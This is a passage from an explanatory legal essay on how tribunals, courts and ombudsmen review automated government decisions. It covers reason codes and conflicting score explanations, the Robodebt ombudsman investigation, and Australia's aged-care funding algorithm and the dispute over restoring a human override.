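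Software makes late explanations much easier to produce. Suppose an agency suspends a claimant's benefit because of a risk score, and calculates which factors raised it only after she has gone to court. How a court should treat the explanation depends on where it came from:

- If the software stored the calculation on the day of the decision, the agency is producing an old record, and the court can accept it as evidence of what the software did.
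- If the agency runs the saved version again with the original inputs, the result is new evidence about an old calculation. It can clarify how the software reached the score, but cannot show that the official had these factors in mind.
- If generative AI reads the file and writes a justification, the court should treat it as it would a lawyer's argument. The AI's text may be persuasive, but nobody relied on it when making the decision.

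A new calculation can also change the stated reason. If the agency cited past overpayments in its original letter and now cites late income reports, it is in much the same position as the council in *Ermakov*, even if both explanations are mathematically correct.

### When is a reason code enough?

The shortest codes come from drop-down menus. An official selects "capital over limit" and the computer prints a matching sentence. This can be adequate. If a claim had to arrive by 30 April and the letter says it arrived on 3 May, a claimant who accepts those dates knows why it was refused.

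A reason code is not adequate if it leaves out the point in dispute. The woman in the bank-data case already knows how much is in the account and what the limit is, but she needs to know why the official thought the money was hers. English law allows reasons to be brief, but they must explain the decision on the main disputed issues, as the House of Lords held in *South Bucks District Council v Porter (No 2)* (2004). A code that names only the savings limit does not explain why the official rejected her account. The official may have had no better option, since the menu of codes may not include "did not accept that the money belongs to someone else".

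Michigan once stopped food assistance automatically when a recipient's details matched a police list of outstanding felony warrants. It sent notices that cited a "criminal justice disqualification" and told people to contact the police. Walter Barry lost his benefits because somebody else had used his identity. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the notices did not explain enough, and that Michigan was disqualifying people whom federal law did not disqualify. The code correctly reported a match, but the match did not prove what mattered, which was whether Barry had committed a crime or was running from the police.

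Template text, such as the ready-made refusal reasons in Chinook, is longer but may not give much more information. Officials can have good reasons to reuse wording. If fifty applicants leave out the same document, identical explanations are fair and probably clearer than improvised ones. Karas and Asadi note that Canadian judges accept stock language if they can still see that the officer considered the particular case.

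A useful test of a stated reason is whether it would justify refusing almost anyone in the same position. In refusing Mehrara, the officer stated that her ties to Iran were weaker because her son was coming with her. The Federal Court quoted an earlier ruling that refusing a student because a child is coming too amounts to refusing everyone who brings a family member. The officer's sentence did not explain why Mehrara in particular would fail to go home, whether the officer typed it or selected it.

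Some codes come from a model instead of an official. The software calculates a score, works out how much each factor added to it, and prints a label for the factor that added the most. The label depends on whom the software compares the claimant with, even though it looks more objective than a code picked from a menu.

### One score with two different explanations

Suppose an agency scores claimants for risk using the formula 2*a* + 5*b* + *c*, where *a* is the number of late income reports, *b* is the number of past overpayments and *c* is the number of recent cash deposits. A claimant has six late reports, two overpayments and nine deposits, so her score is 12 + 10 + 9 = 31. The agency suspends payment at 25 or more.

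The software explains the score by subtracting another person's figures from hers and multiplying each difference by its weight. The average claimant has five late reports, no overpayments and eight deposits, while a typical accepted claimant has no late reports, one overpayment and no deposits.

| Factor | Her points | Points above the average claimant | Points above a typical accepted claimant |
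|---|---|---|---|
| Late reports (*a*) | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Overpayments (*b*) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Cash deposits (*c*) | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 31 | 13 | 26 |

Her overpayments stand out when she is compared with the average claimant, so the code refers to *b*. When she is compared with a typical accepted claimant, her late reports stand out instead, so the code refers to *a* and overpayments become the least important factor. Her score and the formula don't change, and the arithmetic is correct in both explanations.

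American lenders face the same choice when they tell people why a credit-scoring system turned them down. The official commentary on Regulation B, the federal rule on equal credit opportunity, lets lenders compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. These rules do not govern benefits agencies, but they show that the problem is practical.

The choice of code can affect whether the claimant wins. Suppose one of her overpayments was the agency's mistake, and three of her reports were late because its website was down. If the letter lists only overpayments, she will probably contest only those. Correcting the overpayment count reduces her score to 26, so the suspension stands. If the letter lists only late reports, correcting them reduces the score to 25, which is still too high. Correcting both reduces it to 20, and she gets her payments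 back.

A reviewer should therefore ask for every factor, the figures behind each one and the comparison the software used. They should check all the figures against the evidence, including figures the code does not mention. Even a correct figure may not mean what the score implies. Nine cash deposits might be undeclared wages or a sister's repayments on a loan. The code cannot show which they are, or that an overpayment deserves five points.

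More complicated models create further disagreement between methods. Software might add ten points only when a claimant has both late reports and cash deposits. One method would assign ten points to each factor, because removing either would remove all ten. A method based on Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors, would assign five to each, and both answers are defensible.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six popular explanation methods and found they often gave conflicting results, including about which factors mattered most. The data scientists interviewed for the study usually had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations and often relied on personal preference.

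Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this is especially serious when the giver and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. An agency defending a suspension could try several explanation methods and present the result that suits it best. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are unsuitable for achieving the law's aims. That seems too strong for a simple formula, where the agency can avoid the problem by disclosing the whole calculation. It is more convincing for a complex model whose workings nobody can check directly. An agency that uses such a model should at least choose its explanation method before any dispute arises and apply it to everyone.

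### How a tribunal and a court should use each entry

A tribunal deciding a case afresh and a court conducting a judicial review should use the same entries differently. The main British and Australian tribunals are not bound by the strict rules of evidence, so they can usually admit a note and then decide how much to trust it. The table covers the bank-data case and assumes the file also contains a computed code and a later explanation.

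| Entry | Tribunal deciding afresh | Court in judicial review |
|---|---|---|
| "Phoned claimant 14:10, no answer" | Weigh it against her account and any phone records | Consider it if she says she had no chance to explain; if she disputes the call, ask for proper proof |
| "Money in account is hers" | Treat it as an assertion, and decide from the bank statements and her evidence | Ask what evidence the official had and whether he answered hers |
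| "Mother story is the usual excuse" | Give it no weight as evidence about her | Ask whether it suggests prejudgment or a failure to consider her case |
| "Over savings limit" | Use it to identify the rule in dispute | Ask whether it explains enough, together with any notes |
| Code computed from a risk score | Use it to find facts that need checking | Ask whether the official relied on it, and whether he was entitled to |
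| Explanation written after the challenge | Treat it as argument, and let her answer it | Accept clarification, but not a new reason |

The tribunal and the court may therefore reach opposite results from the same file. If the notes are careless but the mother's bank statements show that the money was never hers, the tribunal should find against the claimant, while a court might set the decision aside because the official ignored her explanation. If the notes are careful but the mother comes to the hearing and convincingly explains the account, the tribunal should find for the claimant, but a court would probably leave the decision alone because the official dealt reasonably with the evidence available at the time.

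A tribunal should be slow to infer that something did not happen just because the file does not mention it. A missing note of a phone call is good evidence against the agency if its staff must log every call, but weak evidence if they record only the calls they think important. Similarly, if an official says a claimant never gave an explanation, but the form had no space for one, the official may have heard it and not written it down.

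Repetition can also make a note look stronger than it is. "Money in account is hers" may appear in the first official's entry, the reviewer's report and the agency's submission to the tribunal. If the reviewer copied it from the entry and the agency's representative copied it from the report, the tribunal still has only the first official's opinion on that point.

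## What can an ombudsman demand and decide?

A tribunal usually works from the file that the agency sends it. An ombudsman can look for what is missing from the file, question the officials who wrote it and often read the agency's legal advice, but can usually only recommend a remedy.

### What makes the office independent

The main international standard is the Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), known as the Venice Principles. The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. The principles do not bind governments, although the Council's member governments have endorsed them.

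Under the Principles, parliament should preferably elect the ombudsman by a qualified majority, after a public selection based on merit. The ombudsman's term should be longer than that of the appointing body, and should preferably be a single term of at least seven years, since an ombudsman hoping for reappointment has a reason to avoid criticising those who decide on it. Only incapacity or misconduct should justify removal, and nobody may give the ombudsman instructions. The law should guarantee an adequate budget, which the state should not cut during the year unless it also cuts the budgets of other institutions. Auditors may check whether the spending was lawful, but may not assess the ombudsman's choice of priorities. The ombudsman should report publicly to parliament at least once a year.

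Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman meets some of these standards. Under the *Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967*, the monarch appoints the ombudsman for no more than seven years, with no reappointment. The Principles state a preference for at least seven years, so only a full seven-year term satisfies both them and the Act. Removal for misbehaviour requires a request from both Houses. But the Treasury must approve the office's staff numbers and expenses. Because it can limit how many investigators the ombudsman hires, it has some influence over how much the office investigates, even if it never comments on a case.

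The Parliament of Australia's *Ombudsman Act 1976* requires the Commonwealth Ombudsman to consult the responsible minister before reaching a final opinion, if the minister asks. The Ombudsman must also let an agency respond before criticising it in a report, but does not have to give the complainant a chance to appear. The agency therefore has a stronger right to be heard than the complainant, although it is fair to hear from an agency before criticising it. Consulting a minister does not mean taking instructions from one.

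### What an ombudsman can compel

The British and Australian Acts give ombudsmen powers much like a court's, and in some respects stronger.

| | UK Parliamentary Ombudsman | Commonwealth Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| Who must supply documents | Ministers, officials and anyone else who has relevant material | Anyone who has relevant material |
| Witnesses | The same powers as the High Court | Can summon people and question them on oath |
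| Legal privilege | The Crown cannot claim the privileges it has in court | No excuse for refusing |
| Cabinet deliberations | Out of reach | Out of reach if the Attorney-General certifies that disclosure would harm the public interest |
| If someone refuses | A court can punish it like contempt | The Federal Court can order them to comply |

Australian officials cannot refuse to give the Ombudsman confidential legal advice, as a party to litigation normally could, or refuse to answer because they might incriminate themselves. In return, nobody can use their answers as evidence against them, except in a few cases, such as a prosecution for giving the Ombudsman false information.

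Ombudsmen can have this access because they investigate in private and are not the agency's opponent. Documents that an agency discloses in court normally go to the person suing it, whereas an ombudsman may use the same documents to work out what happened without passing them on. In Britain a minister can forbid the ombudsman from revealing a document if doing so would harm the public interest, but the ombudsman can still read it.

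An ombudsman also does not need the complainant to guess what the agency is hiding. Fatemah Mehrara could not get the visa officer's working notes because they were not relevant to anything she had alleged. An ombudsman with these powers could have asked for such notes without guessing what they contained, if the department had not already deleted them.

The British power extends beyond government to "any other person" with relevant information, as *Obtaining information from an overmighty subject* points out. That would include a company that supplied an agency's software. The company has the same protections as in an ordinary civil case, such as privilege for its own lawyers' advice, but trade secrecy alone does not normally justify withholding a document in such a case.

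However, complainants may never see this material. If an ombudsman reads confidential test results and concludes that the software works properly, the complainant cannot easily ask an expert to check the results. A tribunal might obtain less evidence, but the claimant could usually respond to it.

### Recommendations and their limits

People normally have to complain to the Parliamentary Ombudsman through a member of the House of Commons. The ombudsman usually cannot investigate if they could have gone to a tribunal or court, unless it would be unreasonable to expect them to. A British claimant who thinks software miscounted her income should therefore usually appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. The ombudsman is more useful for problems a tribunal cannot put right, such as a six-month delay in answering her letters.

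The 1967 Act also does not let the ombudsman question the merits of a discretionary decision that an agency took without maladministration. The same limit applies to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (LGSCO), which investigates English councils. LGSCO's *Joint Working Manual* says that the ombudsmen cannot question a decision merely because they might have reached a different one. Legal Action Group's *The meaning of maladministration* quotes a judge's ruling that an ombudsman who finds no maladministration "must go no further".

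Suppose the elderly man complains to LGSCO about his ten hours of home care. If the official read the doctor's letter, considered his falls at night and reasonably decided on ten hours, the ombudsman cannot recommend fourteen just because fourteen seems better. If the official never read the letter, the ombudsman can find fault and recommend a new assessment. This limit on the ombudsman would be less help to a council that had let its software decide the hours, because nobody would have exercised the council's discretion, and that failure is arguably maladministration in itself.

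The Commonwealth Ombudsman can criticise on broader grounds, including mistakes of fact, lawful action that followed an unreasonable rule, and action that was "otherwise, in all the circumstances, wrong". The Ombudsman can recommend that an agency cancel or change a decision, give reasons for it, or alter the rule behind it.

An ombudsman's report does not replace the agency's decision. If an Australian agency does not respond adequately to a report, the Ombudsman can inform the Prime Minister and then Parliament. The British ombudsman can put a special report before Parliament if an injustice has not been remedied.

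One lesser-known Australian power does have a direct legal effect. The Ombudsman can issue a certificate of delay when an agency takes unreasonably long over a decision that has no legal deadline and that a tribunal could review. The law then treats the agency as having refused, so the person can go to the tribunal. This could help someone whom software has sorted into a slow queue.

Recommendations can also work without being binding. The introduction to Kirkham's history of the Parliamentary Ombudsman, written about 40 years after the office opened, argues that its lack of binding power has not made the office significantly less effective. In Finland, an ombudsman criticised automated tax decisions in 2019, and a law on automated decisions followed in 2023. An ombudsman can recommend steps that a court hearing one person's case would seldom order, such as correcting the software and checking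 the cases of everyone else it affected. But the agency has to agree, so recommendations are weakest when the agency has the most to lose by following them.

### The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 guide

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) describes what agencies should have in place before anyone complains. It covers systems that make decisions and systems that only help officials make them. The Ombudsman updated the guide in March 2025 with the information regulator and the Attorney-General's Department, and later used it to criticise the automatic cancellation of job seekers' payments.

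People must be able to dispute either kind of decision. Where legislation does not provide for a review, the agency should offer an internal review "by a staff member". It should also offer ways to challenge the decision outside the agency, such as a complaint to the Ombudsman or an application to a tribunal or court.

Much of the guide concerns what a reviewer would need to see. The system should automatically produce an audit trail that shows each step of the decision and links it to the relevant law or policy. The trail should record who made the final decision and when, and who changed what, and users must not be able to alter it. Where a decision involves discretion or judgement, the system should record the official's reasoning so that internal and external reviewers can find and understand it. The agency may also need to run old versions of its rules, for example to make a backdated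 decision.

Officials may edit the statement of reasons they send to the person, but not the audit trail. This is sensible because they can make the statement readable, and a reviewer can still check it against the trail. If officials write that they carefully considered a doctor's report, but the trail shows that nobody opened it, the reviewer has reason to investigate.

The guide is much less precise about the reviewer. Neither the main text nor the detailed checklist requires the staff member to be new to the case, senior to the original decision-maker or independent of the team that built the system. On review, the checklist covers only whether "review options" exist, so an agency could meet it even if the reviewer were the official who entered the disputed figure.

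Other rules, including the common-law rule against bias, may still disqualify that official. But agencies are likely to consult a practical guide when they design a system, and a claimant probably won't know who typed in the figure. The guide could easily have recommended a reviewer who took no part in the decision or in designing the rules it applied. That would still have been only advice, since the checklist is not mandatory.

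### What the Ombudsman did not see about Robodebt

An audit trail would not have exposed Robodebt's main fault, its unlawful averaging of income. The evidence of official doubts was in legal advice from 2014, before the scheme began.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation into Robodebt on 10 January 2017 after many complaints. The office asked the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, for relevant documents, including legal advice, according to its press release *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). It did not receive the 2014 advice. The department provided some advice, but Ombudsman staff had doubts about it, according to The New Daily's *Senior official claims department was double crossed on legality of robodebt* (2023).

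Louise Macleod, a senior official in the Ombudsman's office, told the royal commission that her team had been concerned about averaging. The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt* reports that she could not persuade the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, to include those concerns in the final report. The report, published in April 2017, identified flaws in the scheme but did not call averaging unlawful, even though Terry Carney had reached that conclusion at the tribunal in March.

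According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), Macleod also told the commission that the office would have publicly called for an end to the scheme if it had seen the 2014 advice. She was speaking with hindsight, but her claim is plausible because a legal doubt is much harder to leave out of a report when the government's own lawyers have expressed it.

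In 2023 the royal commission found that some officials had stalled and "withheld key documents that fell within the scope of the requests" (quoted in InnovationAus' *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat*). The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated some of the people involved. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or attempted to, partly by leaving the 2014 advice out of the response to the first request.

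The royal commission also blamed the Ombudsman's office. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public servant*, it found that the investigation "did more harm than good" because supporters of the scheme could use the report to deflect criticism. Glenn took none of the available steps to settle whether averaging was lawful, and could at least have published a passage on legality that his staff had drafted. He conceded to the commission that he should have taken the matter to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal.

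The Commonwealth Ombudsman had more power than it used in 2017. It requested documents under section 8 of its Act, which lets it make whatever inquiries it thinks fit, but section 9 lets it issue a binding notice and question people on oath. It had also told a law reform inquiry, in *ALRC Inquiry into Client Legal Privilege and Federal Investigatory Bodies* (2007), that it could obtain privileged legal advice. An official determined to mislead the Ombudsman might have ignored a binding notice too, but at greater personal risk.

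### The duty to assist

Since 15 February 2025, Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* has required officials to use their "best endeavours" to assist the Ombudsman, and agency heads to ensure that their agencies as a whole do so. Investigators can now search an agency's electronic records remotely after giving written notice. It is an offence for an agency head not to provide reasonable help with such a search, unless it would create an unacceptable security risk.

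The duty directly addresses what went wrong in 2017. In *Enhanced oversight of the APS*, the Australian Public Service Commission advises staff to hand over everything that could reasonably be relevant, even if the Ombudsman did not specifically ask for it. An official could no longer justify withholding the 2014 advice by reading a request narrowly.

The new offences concern access to premises and records and do not cover leaving a document out of a reply. An official who breaches the general duty to assist may instead face disciplinary action under the public service's code of conduct. Remote access may therefore matter more than the duty, because investigators who can search the records themselves rely less on officials to choose what to send.

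Remote access should also help investigators examine software, since they can copy logs and old versions of the rules. But the power covers only reading and copying records. Investigators would probably have to ask the agency to rerun a case to find out how a different income figure would change the claimant's result.

The new law also cannot make an ombudsman publish an awkward legal conclusion. The 2025 report on job seekers is encouraging because the Ombudsman said plainly that two agencies had acted contrary to law.

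### Should ombudsmen investigate without a complaint?

The Robodebt investigation followed many complaints, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate even if nobody has complained. The Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate only after a complaint from someone who claims to have suffered injustice. The Venice Principles recommend that ombudsmen be able to start investigations on their own initiative.

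The UK's Ethics and Integrity Commission, an official body that advises on standards in public life, is considering whether English ombudsmen should do more to investigate systemic faults. Commission member Ewen Fergusson reports in *Ombudsman Review*, a November 2026 update, that ombudsmen in Wales and Northern Ireland can already open investigations on their own initiative. The evidence suggests that this power has helped uncover maladministration affecting vulnerable people who might not be able to complain.

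The case for this power is particularly strong when agencies use software. People often do not know that a score affected their case, and those who do may see only a small personal loss. If a program wrongly takes £3 a week from 20,000 claimants, perhaps none of them will think it worth writing to a member of parliament. An ombudsman who could look at the whole system would see that claimants were losing more than £3 million a year.

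The main objection, which Fergusson raises, is that ombudsmen could neglect individual complaints if they divert resources to structural change. Fergusson also notes that AI is already contributing to a rise in cases. If an office has 100 investigators who each close 100 complaints a year, and ten of them spend a year studying one benefits system, the office will close 1,000 fewer complaints unless it gets more money. The study is worthwhile if the agency then corrects a fault that affects 20,000 people, but not if the agency ignores the report.

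Robodebt suggests a more serious objection to own-initiative investigations, since the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation was one of them. A report on a whole system carries more authority than a finding about one complaint, so it does more damage if it omits the main fault. This is a reason to make such investigations thorough, not to forbid them. An ombudsman who examines a system should settle whether it is lawful or say openly that the question is unresolved. Australia's Ombudsman can ask the Administrative Review Tribunal for an advisory opinion on such a question.

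A British power to investigate without a complaint would also need to fit with the rule that bars the ombudsman from investigating most cases a tribunal could hear. Benefit claimants can nearly always appeal to a tribunal, so if the rule applied to these investigations too, the ombudsman might be unable to examine the benefits software that affects the most people. A better rule would let the ombudsman investigate the system and leave individual claims to the tribunal.

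The Commission plans to publish its final report in February 2027. Parliament would have to change the law before the Parliamentary Ombudsman could open an investigation without a complaint.

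## What if the reviewer has no power to change the algorithm's result?

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much government-funded home care each older person receives under Australia's Support at Home programme. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), no official may replace the algorithm's result, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the system on 26 October 2026. People can ask for a review, and some succeed. But a reviewer who reads everything and concludes that the result is wrong may still have to confirm it if the law allows no other outcome.

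### How the tool sets a person's funding

A trained assessor visits or phones the older person and records their health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. The assessor also uses any of the tool's 11 clinically validated tests that the person needs, such as those for memory or mobility. An algorithm turns the answers into a classification, which determines the person's funding. A separate algorithm determines how urgent the case is.

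Emails and talking points that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information describe three layers in the calculation: what the person can do, how far existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their care more complex than other people's. Suppose two women both need help to shower, but one has a daughter who comes every morning and the other lives alone. The second layer would treat them differently even though they have the same abilities. The third layer uses regression equations, which are formulas that add up weighted factors.

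An official called an assessment delegate formally decides the classification. But a delegate who must accept the algorithm's level uses no judgement in setting it, so the decision is in substance automated.

The department built the algorithm on data from 22,002 assessments, collected in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the data, mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. It did not examine whether the system would perform well enough to decide funding without a human. It advised running such systems for a period before they directly affect anyone's funding, and urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone.

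The data on some conditions were thin. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most 660 people, completed each of three scales, one for depression and two for incontinence, probably because most people did not need them. A formula based on such data may work well for typical people but badly for unusual ones, who are the most likely to need an override. People with motor neurone disease may be an example. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the government announced a priority pathway for them in June 2026 after the tool repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases.

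### How the override disappeared

According to Liao, early departmental guidance promised assessors a way to override the algorithm. The released emails show officials working out the legal position shortly before the new system began, and a senior official circulated a summary on 14 October 2025. Under section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024, delegates decide a person's classification level but must follow the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe.

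A message scheduled for 31 October then announced a new edition of the assessment manual, which limited overrides to recommendations for residential care and for short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. Assessors were not to use them to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. According to the department's talking points, this was because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 is "prescriptive" and does not allow a different level.

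The department blacked out its legal advice and much of the officials' discussion before releasing the emails. In one passage that was left visible, from 19 October, an official said that draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The issue was probably whether anyone had legal authority to depart from the algorithm. Officials may therefore have dropped the override because they thought the rules did not allow it, rather than because they distrusted assessors.

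The government could have changed the rules. Three days before the start, the department warned the minister, Sam Rae, that assessors would have no power to override the algorithm, according to the Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*.

The department said home-care assessors had no legal power to change the result, but the software still had an override function, which prompted the assessor to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and to raise any use outside the guidance with the organisations that employ assessors. The reverse happened to Australian job seekers, whose payments the computer cancelled automatically although the law gave officials a choice.

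### What the review figures show

Liao reports that the department received 989 requests to review the tool's decisions in the roughly seven months to early June 2026. It had received 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old assessment system, so the monthly rate rose about tenfold. Press coverage may have prompted some of the requests, but an increase this large suggests that many more people were unhappy with their results.

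The department had finalised 606 of the requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of finalised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not explained | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers affirmed or changed 224 decisions, and changed 132 of them (59%). Because 65 requests are unexplained, the true share could be as low as 46%, if reviewers affirmed all 65 decisions, or as high as 68%, if they changed them all.

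We can't tell from these figures how often the algorithm is wrong. The people who ask for a review are probably those with the most reason to complain, and they are a small minority. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If it continued at that rate, fewer than 1% of the people assessed in the next system's first seven months had asked for a review by June. Many of the others may have been satisfied, but some may have been too ill to complain or unaware that they could.

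The 59% does not show that reviewers can overrule the algorithm either. If an assessor recorded that a man walks unaided when he needs a walking frame, a reviewer who corrects that answer may get a different classification without overruling the algorithm. The figures do not separate corrected answers from other changes, or show how many people received more care as a result.

The withdrawn requests are the largest group and the hardest to interpret. Some people may have withdrawn because a new assessment gave them what they wanted, and others because they learned that the reviewer could not simply choose a higher level. Some of the requests without standing may have come from relatives, since only the older person or their registered supporter can ask for a review. Either has 28 days to do so.

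### What the Ombudsman found

EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no authority to replace the algorithm's result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how their answers produced the result.

The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. The first was that people should be able to seek a review and get a plain-language explanation, and that the department should publish its business rules and algorithms. People could already ask for a review of their home-care classification, so the department presumably fell short on the explanations and the published rules. The second was that a body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

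The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both statements can be true, because an expert can follow a regression equation more easily than many machine-learning models, but only if somebody publishes it. The official acknowledged that the Rules did not specify the equations. On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but was not yet sure that independent experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

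The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people received a wrong one. It therefore supports criticism of how the department runs the system, but does not establish that the system gives people too little care. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. The examples are worth investigating, but they cannot show how common errors are, and providers stand to gain from higher funding.

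The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department's reply noted the proposal and cited its own, more limited escalation process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027.

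### The case for a fixed result

The department argues that aged-care funding is limited and that a standard method shares it consistently and fairly. According to its talking points, people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same funding.

This argument is serious, partly because the system is large. The department awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts to assessment organisations, and about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. If every assessor could raise a person's level, funding might depend on which organisation visited or how well the person's family argued. Assessors might also raise levels more often than they lower them, since they have to face the older person but don't have to pay for the care.

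However, assessors still use judgement under a fixed formula, because they choose the answers. The department has blamed wrong results on the people who enter them, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. If two assessors would describe the same person differently, that person's funding may depend on which one visits. Assessors who can't change a result they think is wrong also have a reason to exaggerate a person's difficulties. That would help the person but make the file less accurate and harder for a later reviewer to trust.

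The formula may also consistently treat a whole group of people badly. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that no studies show how well the integrated assessments predict people's service use or outcomes. It also argues that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that these errors compound. The compounding is less certain, because assessors do not use every test on every person and errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

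A limited override could preserve much of the consistency. The department could require delegates to give written reasons for departing from the algorithm, and could compare how often each organisation requested a departure. An organisation that made unusually many requests might be too generous, or might serve people whom the formula handles badly. The written reasons would help the department tell which.

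### The Senate's attempts to restore the override

The Senate passed a bill to restore human override on 2 July 2026 (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokesperson, introduced the bill, and the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it. It would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output when, in their clinical judgement, it was wrong. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the algorithm had got it wrong could be reassessed.

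Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the governing Labor Party opposed the bill, while Rae promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight. The bill must pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, to become law, and according to the Change.org petition, the government is blocking it.

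In August the Senate voted to scrap the automated assessments, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation*. In November a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, as Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, makes the fair point that an override would not correct the faults in the software. It would help only the people whose assessors noticed a mistake.

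### Would a tribunal be any freer?

Someone unhappy with the department's internal review can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. Under the Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024, the tribunal has the original decision-maker's powers and discretions, but no general power to award whatever it thinks fair. If section 78 of the Aged Care Act requires a delegate to follow the prescribed criteria, the tribunal must follow them too.

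Suppose the elderly man who falls at night lived in Australia, and the algorithm put him at level 3 although his assessor thought he needed level 5. The tribunal's options would depend on what had gone wrong:

- If the assessor recorded that he can dress himself and he cannot, the tribunal can correct the answer and apply the level that follows from it.
- If the software did not follow the Rules, the tribunal should apply the Rules instead of the software's result.
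- If the answers are right and the software followed the Rules, but the Rules take no account of falls at night, the tribunal will probably have to confirm level 3, even if it agrees with the assessor.

The tribunal would have more freedom if the ban on overrides were only policy. Australian tribunals usually follow lawful government policy, but may depart from it if it would be unjust in a particular case. Scarr (2026) pointed out in *Senate Speech* that the ban appears in a user guide for assessors, while section 81-10 of the Rules does not mention overriding. Scarr, who sits on the committee that scrutinised the Rules, said nobody had suggested there would be such a ban.

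That is a good complaint about what Parliament was told, but a weaker legal argument. When a rule fixes which level follows from which criteria, officials need a legal power to choose another level, and they do not gain that power just because the rule doesn't forbid overrides.

The man might do better by challenging the third layer of the calculation. The department itself says the Act requires delegates to use criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe, but the official who defended the algorithm's transparency wrote that the Rules do not specify the equations for compounding factors. The man could argue that the tribunal is not bound by weights missing from the Rules, and can decide for itself how much these factors increase his needs. The department would presumably answer that the Rules validly rely on the tool's calculation. The outcome would depend on the exact wording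 of the Rules.

On judicial review, a court could also consider this argument and hold a rule invalid if it went beyond what the Act allows. Such a ruling might help everyone the rule affects, but the court would not normally choose the man's level.

Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged-care advisory panel, has compared the system to Robodebt. Home-care claimants may be worse off in one respect. Tribunal members could reject Robodebt's debts because the law did not support the calculation. If the home-care calculation is lawful, the tribunal has to apply it even when the result seems unreasonable.

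The Ombudsman's proposal would therefore help at the tribunal as well as inside the department. If delegates could replace a clinically inappropriate result with their own decision, the tribunal would normally have the same power, and the man could argue for level 5. The route due in January 2027 will help him there only if it gives delegates a legal power that the tribunal can also use. The escalation pathway that Liao describes only lets assessors revise the answers they enter, and the algorithm still sets the funding level. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the pathway "a sensible approach" but said the government needed to clarify how people could appeal.

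### Arkansas and the rule-making argument

Arkansas had a similar dispute over a Medicaid programme that pays for care at home for people who might otherwise need a nursing home. State nurses used to assess each person and use their own judgement to decide the hours of care. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that put people into groups according to their assessment answers and gave each group a set number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood and others affected went to court.

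In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the algorithm to cut the plaintiffs' care. The court held that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed in showing that the state had not given the public proper notice of the new rule. People who read the notice could not have known that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion, so they had no real chance to object. The court did not rule on whether the algorithm was accurate or whether nurses should have the final say.

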